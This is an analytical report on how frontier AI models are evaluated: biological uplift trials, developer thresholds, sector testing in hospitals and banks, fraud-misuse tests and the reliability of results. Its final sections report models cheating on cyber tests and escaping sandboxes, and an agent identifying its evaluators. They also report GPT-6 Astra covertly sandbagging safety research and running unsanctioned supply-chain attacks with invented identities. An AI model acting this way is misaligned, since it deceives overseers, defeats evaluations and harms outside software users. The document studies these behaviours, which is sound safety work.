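Under this rubric, an answer that misses an essential item can't score more than 4. One model writes two polished pages that cover everything except mixing. It earns 8 points, which the rule cuts to 4. Another writes six plain lines with the three essential items and the clean tips, and scores 7. Without the rule, the polished answer would have scored higher, although a beginner who followed it would probably get most of the tubes wrong.

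Scoring a protocol requires knowing which omissions would ruin the experiment and which are minor. UK AISI checked its rubric by having people carry out some of the protocols in a laboratory.

Even perfect instructions don't guarantee a good result. In a laboratory trial published in 2026, beginners had to make 15 dilutions of a yellow food dye, all within 5% of the target. So few succeeded at first that on the second day the researchers added a 10% standard to let people move on to the next task.

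### Uplift studies

That trial was an uplift study, and its results differ sharply from those of studies done on paper or on computers. Anthropic ran a paper-based uplift study in 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The index listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

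Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio used computer-based tasks, described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial. In November 2026 the developer Reflection reported a smaller trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*.

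| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan, up to two days | Claude without safeguards, or internet only | Notable uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | Several models, or internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Several models, or internet only | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
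| Reflection, 2026 | 20 people | Written plan | Beam or Kimi K3 | No significant difference |

UK AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the model group a success rate of 54%.

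Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the 57 novices did coding tasks, and only ten people, none with a science background, took the written and multiple-choice tests. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which is more telling because it suggests the novices weren't getting the best out of them. About 90% of the novices reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

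The laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocols, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included useless ones. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main goal was to complete three tasks, using a harmless virus, that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without.

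This is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures favoured the models. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

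The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the weeks, the participants with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

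The results of UK AISI's unpublished laboratory studies seem more positive. The institute reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell culture task. Without the institute's data, outsiders cannot tell whether the tasks, the models or the participants explain the difference.

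Reflection's trial had a different problem because it compared Beam with the open-weight Kimi K3 and had no group without a model. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but this design can only show whether one model helps more than the other. Comparing a new model with a freely available one does make sense for measuring how much danger the release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase in danger can look small while the total keeps growing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) instead measures uplift against other public resources, such as internet search and published research.

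### Developers set the thresholds

Developers currently decide how much uplift is too much. In their safety frameworks, they define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for instance, applies such a framework to GPT-6 Astra, which received a Critical rating for cyberattacks under it.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

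CB-1 is hard to apply because nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that this is difficult to judge with full confidence. The company treats the model as if it meets CB-1 and applies filters, access controls and other protections. It used similar reasoning in 2025, when it strengthened the protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic science training.

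The automated scores for Mythos 5.1 give little reassurance. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts average 0.22. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. The order of those two was reversed on an older implementation of the same test, where Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so gaps this small reflect differences in the software more than differences between the models.

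For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on human judgement. Experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

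Another exercise tested whether a model could make up for missing expertise in a defensive task. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

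Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The model produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. Those mistakes would hinder beginners more than a well-funded team, which would probably have people who could catch some of them. Anthropic had called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

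*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.1 but not with how Anthropic reached it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemistry. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, the critique estimates that the human competitors had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although Anthropic had given outside evaluators a version of the model to test for other risks. Outside experts did rate scenarios, but this wasn't an independent assessment because Anthropic chose the questions and drew the conclusions.

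### Governments supply the specialists

Governments have intelligence on likely attackers and specialists who know how weapons programmes work. Some of this knowledge is public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. This is relevant to CB-2 because a state is the most obvious example of a well-funded team.

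The rest reaches companies through joint work. An earlier Anthropic system card lists among its biological tests an exercise with CAISI in which specialists probed the model for abilities above the level that Opus 4 had triggered. CAISI's specialists could compare the model's answers with what they know of real programmes, and the company could use their verdict without seeing that knowledge. The government advises, while the company sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

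The need for joint work is clearest with nuclear weapons, because so much of the subject is classified that a company can't easily write or mark its own test. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless ones. It built the classifier with American national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In early tests the classifier sorted 96% of conversations correctly. It is a safeguard and doesn't measure what a model can do, but building it, like writing a test, required the few people who can recognize a dangerous question.

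### Do high scores mean real danger?

Sceptics can point to the laboratory trial, in which models that beat experts on virology tests didn't help beginners finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Even the companies that use written tests doubt some of them. Anthropic plans to drop one on evading DNA suppliers' order checks, because a good score may not mean that the designs would work.

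One response from people who rely on the tests is that the trial was too small to settle the matter. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, interprets the results as a sign that models may provide some uplift. Another response is that the trial used models from mid-2025 and beginners with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case.

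Results on written work have also changed quickly. The research organisation RAND gave the same attack-planning exercise to 15 teams, some with a model and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference, but the models dated from summer 2023. Two years later, novices with models did far better on written and computer-based tasks than those without. The studies differ too much to show a trend, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift figures across types of study at all, but a null result in this field can still go out of date quickly.

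The best argument for these tests is that they give developers an inexpensive way to rule out danger, since a model that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes one reason to think the model is safe, and adding an unnecessary filter does much less harm than missing a real threat. Anthropic reasoned this way about Opus 4.

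This argument is sound, but it is becoming less useful for the strongest models. They now exceed most of the warning levels, so a developer learns nothing new from another high score and has to rely on expert judgement and uplift studies, the methods that used only three chemists and twenty volunteers. Larger laboratory trials with current models would help most, especially if they followed the advice in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* to report results separately for planning, troubleshooting and physical work, and for beginners and experts. A model might help a beginner plan without helping them pipette, while a trained team may need help only with the planning.

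### Tools that design proteins and molecules

The models that matter here include both chatbots and the specialised AI tools that biologists use to design proteins or predict how a mutation will change a virus. Some developers try to prevent misuse by keeping a tool's code private or by leaving dangerous data out of its training. On 26 October 2026 UK AISI published studies of both precautions.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the study of private code that the institute ran with SecureBio, tested whether an AI agent could rebuild a tool from a published description. The researchers gave four models the original training data or a close substitute, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Each model saw either the paper about the tool or just its abstract, and had three attempts at each task.

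| Tool | What it does | Result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial tool with private code | Designs molecules | All four models roughly matched it | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape | Claude Opus 5 beat it by about 10%, given the paper | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generates protein structures | No clear success | $31 |

The scores somewhat overstate the agents' abilities. For the commercial tool, the test counted only how many designs were chemically valid molecules, not whether they would be useful. ProteinMPNN dates from 2022 and its code is public, and the researchers found signs in most attempts that the models had memorized it. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol got near-perfect scores by returning copies of known proteins, so the researchers didn't count those scores. The other failures on that tool don't prove much, because its published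 code also scored zero when the researchers trained it for 12 hours on the same hardware.

Giving the agents the whole paper instead of the abstract helped only modestly on ProteinMPNN and made no clear difference elsewhere. Withholding the code but publishing a short description may therefore protect less than developers think, at least for simpler tools.

The other study tested data filtering, which removes dangerous material before training. Earlier results gave reason to expect it to work. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering cut a language model's score on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, relative to random guessing, while keeping its useful abilities. UK AISI, working with Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, had found filtering more than ten times as effective as defences added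 later at resisting attempts to retrain a model for harm.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without data on viruses. Removing the viral data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As model size increased, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while the filtered models improved only about a third as much.

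But further training on the filtered-out data restored the lost ability, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. The cost rose steeply with model size, so filtering might be a more durable protection for much larger models. The researchers trained each model only once and tested a single design. They also measured how well the models predict proteins, not how much the models would help an attacker.

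Both studies suggest that controlling the data matters more than controlling the code. The agents that rebuilt the tools already had the training data, and the filtered models recovered only after the researchers gave them the missing sequences. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models stayed weak mainly on those families and didn't compensate by using data from related ones. Restricting access to the most dangerous data could therefore work if the data hasn't been published yet. For protein models, such restrictions come late because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

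## Is there similar sharing for health, finance and infrastructure?

There is very little similar sharing, at least in public. Institutes and other government bodies work on tests for hospitals, banks and power plants, but mostly with specialist testing companies, the police and organisations that use AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have almost no visible role in this work. As of 26 October 2026, none of the posts listed by UK AISI had a title about testing models for medicine or banking. Developers may still run such tests themselves or with a sector's regulator.

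### Mistakes matter more than misuse

Weapons tests measure how much a model could help someone who means harm. In a hospital, the more common danger is that a well-meaning doctor relies on a wrong answer. Refusal, the right response to a request for help with a nerve agent, is usually a failure when a nurse asks about a dose. Elicitation also changes, because hospitals care less about a model's best performance than about its performance in ordinary use, with hurried users and badly scanned records.

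Hospitals and banks also had regulators long before they used language models. In Japan, software that helps to diagnose disease needs approval as a medical device, so the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) excludes it. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has its own programme, AI Airlock, for testing AI medical devices under supervision. An institute that set its own standard for such devices would duplicate this work. The Japanese guide covers a gap in regulation, products just outside the device rules such as health chatbots and tools that draft medical notes. These products are hard to separate from medical devices because patients may use a wellness chatbot to diagnose themselves, regardless of its terms of use.

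Different organisations also hold the evidence. A developer knows how it trained the model, but the hospital has the patient records and can find out which mistakes its doctors caught, and a bank knows which warnings its staff ignore. An institute cannot get this information by testing only the model.

### Following one test through a hospital

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has a language-model tool that summarises a patient's medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. The company Softserve tested the tool in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation (2025).

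The test started from the hospital's main worry, that the tool would extract a fact wrongly or recommend the wrong follow-up for a patient, who might then come back too late.

Softserve then chose the test material. Public medical benchmarks such as MedQA consist largely of exam questions, and a model could answer them all correctly and still miscopy a number from a long report, which is again a problem of construct validity. Softserve therefore used the hospital's historical records, which needed new annotations for automated testing, and a designated doctor advised on what counted as a good result.

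Evaluators usually score such a tool by comparing its final output with an expert's version, perhaps using another model as the judge. Softserve added two checks inside the tool. It compared the facts the model extracted with the expert's list, and ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what they implied for the patient.

To see why this helps, suppose that under a guideline, patients with one or two polyps (small growths in the bowel) should return after five years, and those with three or more after three years. One patient's report records three polyps.

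| Polyps extracted | Follow-up recommended | Right follow-up? | Right facts? | Does the follow-up fit the extracted facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5 years | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 5 years | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3 years | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the tool makes two mistakes that cancel out. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would pass it, but the same mistakes might lead to a wrong recommendation for the next patient. In both middle rows, the tool recommends the wrong follow-up, but one error requires fixing how it reads reports and the other how it applies the guideline.

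Equal weighting can also hide a serious error in an overall score. If a judge model gives ten facts equal weight, a summary that omits only the number of polyps scores 90%. The AI Verify Foundation uses this example to argue that a medical expert should approve the scoring rule, because one missing fact can make a summary useless.

The last step is the setting in which people use the tool. Suppose it makes a serious error in 2% of its drafts. If doctors catch nine errors in ten, 0.2% of drafts go out with a serious error. If they are tired and catch only half, 1% do, even though the model is the same. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore defines an "AI product" as the complete service, including its databases, filters, user interface and disclaimers. Ubie, the company that led work on the Japanese guide, requires a health professional to check and edit every document its hospital tool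 drafts, and spends several months helping each hospital introduce the tool. Only the hospital can measure whether staff still read the drafts carefully a year later.

Rare errors are also hard to find with the resources most testers have. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases. If a tool makes no serious errors in 300 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 200 a year in a hospital that processes 20,000 reports annually. A guest contributor to the pilot's report wrote that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA later repeated the figure in its own guidance. That figure is much too low, because the chance of seeing even one such failure in 10,000 prompts is only 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

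### Who takes part in Singapore and Japan

The Singapore pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 testing firms. About half were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. The organisations gave testers access to their applications or data, and IMDA collected lessons about testing methods. Neither IMDA nor the foundation sought access to the test results. That probably made it easier for banks and hospitals to join, but it also means the pilot provides much better evidence about how to test applications than about how safe they were.

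Several entries were in finance. PwC UK tested a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, measuring how often the drafts invented facts or contradicted their sources, and how much they varied when the inputs stayed the same. The bank also worried about breaking the rules on investment advice, which even an accurate email can do. Another firm, Resaro, took 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant made by Tookitaki and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors. It measured accuracy by checking whether the assistant's written account contained the right names, dates and amounts.

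IMDA drew on the pilot to write voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts that override an application's protections. Testers begin with the application's output, then examine its components to find the source of any fault. IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a shop's enquiry desk. This is sensible, but each company chooses its own standard, so two hospitals could both report a pass with very different error rates.

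IMDA recommends no benchmarks for medicine or banking, and it acknowledges that application developers lack tests suited to their sectors. It thanks Meta, Mistral, banks and Changi General Hospital, among others, for their help. It does not thank OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although Google and Microsoft are members of the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA does point testers to benchmarks that Meta and Microsoft have published on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a model, but these are general security tests that anyone can use.

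A working group of health and technology companies wrote Japan's guide. Its members included the mental health app maker Awarefy, the testing firm SherLOCK and Ubie, but no American frontier developer. The group adapted the Japan AI Safety Institute's ten general evaluation topics, such as privacy and misinformation, to health care, and wrote checklists for each stage from design to daily use. The guide contains no test scores. The institute calls it a first attempt and plans interviews and pilot projects to find out whether companies can use it.

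SherLOCK contributed a case, found using scenarios from Japanese medical practice, in which an AI system recommended that a user diagnose themselves. General safety tests can miss this risk. SherLOCK gave no figures, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells this kind of testing, but the Changi example supports the same point.

The guide does give frontier developers one role, which is publishing system cards. It advises companies to read these before choosing a model and to check whether outsiders have tested it. A hospital can learn about an institute's work with OpenAI or Anthropic this way. But the institute's findings will mostly concern cyberattacks and biology, and the hospital will learn almost nothing from them about how often the model misreads a discharge letter. The guide also warns companies that most providers do not guarantee the accuracy of a model's output,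 so the user is responsible for errors.

Early access to new model versions may be the most useful thing developers could share with hospitals. When a developer replaces a model, every hospital tool built on it needs testing again, and IMDA advises repeating the same benchmarks after such a change. With early access, a hospital could do this before the switch. It could also give the developer a set of realistic but invented patient records to run before each release. Real records would raise privacy problems, but invented ones take effort to make. In the pilot, 13 of the 17 test projects had trouble finding or generating suitable data.

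### Fraud, with help from the police

UK AISI's main published work close to finance is about criminal misuse of AI, so it resembles the weapons tests more than the hospital test. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 14 language models would help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the scoring rubrics. The paper lists no developer as a partner.

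The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims. They wrote two prompts for each stage, so each test was a conversation of 12 prompts. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The researchers also varied the criminal's skills and tried simple jailbreaks. This produced 20,088 combinations, and they ran each one five times.

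A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measured whether a criminal could use the answer directly, and information access measured whether it went beyond what a web search would provide. The judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another on information access, but somewhat less well on actionability.

| | Scored 1 or 2 (refusal or generic help) | Scored 4 or more | Scored 4 or more, "uncensored" models only |
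|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 88.5% | 5.6% | 22.5% |
| Information access | 67.5% | 7.5% | 10.7% |

The "uncensored" models were two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. A criminal's choice of model mattered most in the test, followed by whether the request sounded innocent. The criminal's technical skill made little difference.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the most harmful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures don't fit this claim well. If all 14 models had answered equally many prompts, the two uncensored ones would account for a little over half of the high scores on actionability and only about a fifth of those on information access. Other open models with weak safeguards may have produced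 some of the rest, but a bank can't safely assume that the mainstream models gave no serious help.

The low scores are also less reassuring than they look. The prompts were fixed, so the "criminal" could not follow up on a promising answer, and the study used only low-effort jailbreaks. Experts judged how the models compared with web search, but nobody attempted the same tasks with a search engine alone. Mai and colleagues tested only text, and a caller who imitates a chief executive's voice may be far more convincing than an email. UK AISI announced a partnership on voice AI with the company ElevenLabs in the same month, February 2026.

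A bank would instead want to know whether scams written with a model's help get past its payment checks more often than ordinary scams. Testing this requires both the model and the bank's fraud records. The Network's joint exercise on agents included fraud tasks but did not test this either, because its tools only simulated payments.

### Infrastructure

American work on infrastructure has so far focused more on using AI than on testing it. In December 2025 NIST announced two centres with the non-profit MITRE, one for manufacturing and one to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both, with experts from NIST, industry and universities (MITRE, 2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity*, NIST is investing $20 million.

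The infrastructure centre's main task is to develop AI tools that help security staff protect sites such as power plants and hospitals, and to get operators to adopt them. A NIST spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the work would focus on joint development and pilot testing. The centre's work also includes evaluation, because NIST wants to reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. But a pilot meant to show that a tool is worth adopting differs from an independent test of how it fails.

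The link to frontier developers is indirect. In August 2026, NIST brought both centres into the Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by the Energy Department that applies AI to scientific and technological problems (NIST, 2026). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are giving AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium. These donations could support a great deal of testing, but they are not an exchange of tests or findings.

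UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, described earlier, measures whether a model can attack an industrial control system. A water company that lets an AI agent defend its network also needs to know how often the agent mistakes an engineer's emergency repair for an attack and locks the engineer out. To measure this, testers would need the company's logs and procedures, and probably an engineer who has done such repairs.

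## Can the tests be trusted if a model behaves differently under test?

An institute can usually learn more from a model's success on a test than from its failure. A model that takes over a test network by hacking it clearly has the skills to do so, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack them. It may have had poor prompts, run out of computing budget, refused the task or deliberately held back. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model may be able to do much better.

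Cheating is the exception, because it can raise a score above the model's real ability.

| What happens in the test | Effect on the score | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Testers use weak prompts or tools, or too small a budget | Too low | Put more work into elicitation |
| The model refuses | Too low | Ask the developer for a version without safeguards |
| The model holds back | Too low | Compare its results under different conditions |
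| The model cheats and nobody notices | Too high | Read the transcripts |
| The model cheats and testers mark the attempt as a failure | Possibly too low | Close the shortcut and run the task again |

Testers have fairly good remedies for refusals and weak elicitation, but cheating and holding back are harder to correct for.

### How often models cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (UK AISI, July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its cyber tests attempted it at least some of the time. The institute counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope. Because these tests ask models to hack, breaking into the target computer is part of the task, but breaking into the computer running the test is cheating. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to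 deceive anyone.

UK AISI used another language model to read each run and flag cheating, and compared its results with examples staff had found by hand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
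| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could easily explain the differences among OpenAI's three models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. The true rates may be higher because the checking model can miss cases.

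The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the task and probed the test software for the answer. OpenAI's models mostly did the first two, while Anthropic's more often got around the restrictions of the sandbox, the isolated environment where a test runs. In one case, staff had accidentally set up an impossible task. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own test systems. It did no damage, but UK AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

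### What cheating does to a score

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at test tasks. It cheats in 14 of them and succeeds in 43 of the other 86. If all 14 cheats work and nobody notices, the model scores 57%. If testers count the cheats as failures, it scores 43%, and if they leave those attempts out, it scores 50%. The 50% may still be too high, because a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve will look better when those attempts are left out.

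UK AISI's published scores should not have this problem. Its staff manually review transcripts from every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated undetected. This is reassuring about cheating that staff know how to recognise, but it can't rule out methods nobody has thought of.

Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to UK AISI. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks. NIST gives the example of models that looked up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag exercises. Cutting off internet access would prevent this, but real attackers have internet access, so the test would understate how much the model could help them. Private tasks with no published solution are a better remedy, which gives institutes another reason to keep their questions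 secret.

Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace reading the transcripts. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

This checking takes time, and UK AISI worries that faster releases will pressure outside testers to skip some of it. A tester with one week of access has to choose between running more tests and getting fewer but better scores by reading the transcripts of finished tests.

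### Holding back

Testers cannot yet count on noticing deliberate underperformance, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could hold back undetected when its testers told it to.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had also held back without any such instruction. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, describes the affected work as AI safety research, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, they gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was capabilities research, which aims to make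 models more powerful. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. An open refusal is also much less of a problem for testers, because they know to discard the result, whereas poor work without a refusal looks like a lack of ability. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

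Someone who had seen only the 10% would have underestimated Astra by more than a third. This is worrying for the institutes because their tests ask for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model trained to behave ethically may well have doubts about such requests. But there is no public evidence that Astra held back on an institute's test, and its success at writing exploits shows that it didn't hold back on every dangerous task.

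An institute could easily copy OpenAI's method. Testers could give a model the same task with several descriptions of its purpose, and treat a large gap between the scores as a sign that the lower one doesn't reflect the model's ability. This wouldn't catch a model that held back under every description.

### When the behaviour is what testers want to measure

Changes in behavior under test are a bigger problem for propensity tests than for capability tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, so testers need it to try its best, and it may well do so even if it knows about the test. Propensity tests are meant to measure what a model does in ordinary use. If the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, the results apply only to tests.

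The result is not a lower bound either. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well because it expects to be graded, or unusually badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation can't do harm.

Models can sometimes work out a lot about where they are running. In April 2026 UK AISI described an experiment in which it ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on "metagaming", its term for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it.

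UK AISI nevertheless ran propensity tests in 2025 on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 to check for misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. In April 2026 it published an update on its methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

### The simulations with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, which reports tests of whether the model would attack outside targets without permission. Agents taking cyber tests, including the institute's own, had recently done this to real targets. The institute tested Astra before its public release and asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Language models simulated everything the agent dealt with, using a tool called Petri, so it couldn't harm anyone. OpenAI's cyber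 filters were off.

The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run. Astra picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to use when submitting the code for human review. In some runs it argued against security reviews that had correctly flagged the problem.

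Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, although it was run on a smaller set of tests.

UK AISI then told the model more plainly that anything not on the list of targets was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, the number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If UK AISI picked those scenarios using the same 50 runs, the first figure is probably a little too high, because some scenarios would have been picked by chance. That can't account for a drop from 52% to 8%, so the clearer instruction almost certainly helped. Many of the original attacks may have happened because the model read vague rules loosely, but 8% is still a high rate for something the new instructions plainly ruled out.

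Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The simulation could reply only with an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the message. Astra also argued that an attack would do no harm, that no rule forbade it or that there was no other way to finish the task. A real company might well have an automatic reply like this, which makes the scenario more realistic. But a human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks, and the tests didn't measure that.

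UK AISI acknowledges that Astra may have detected the simulation, and that this might explain some of its behaviour. If so, the model correctly concluded that an attack would do no harm. The 29.2% figure does not predict how often Astra attacks software projects in ordinary use, where the filters are on and most users ask for nothing like this. The comparison with Sol is more informative because both models faced the same kind of simulation, though newer models may be better at recognising simulations, which could explain part of the rise.

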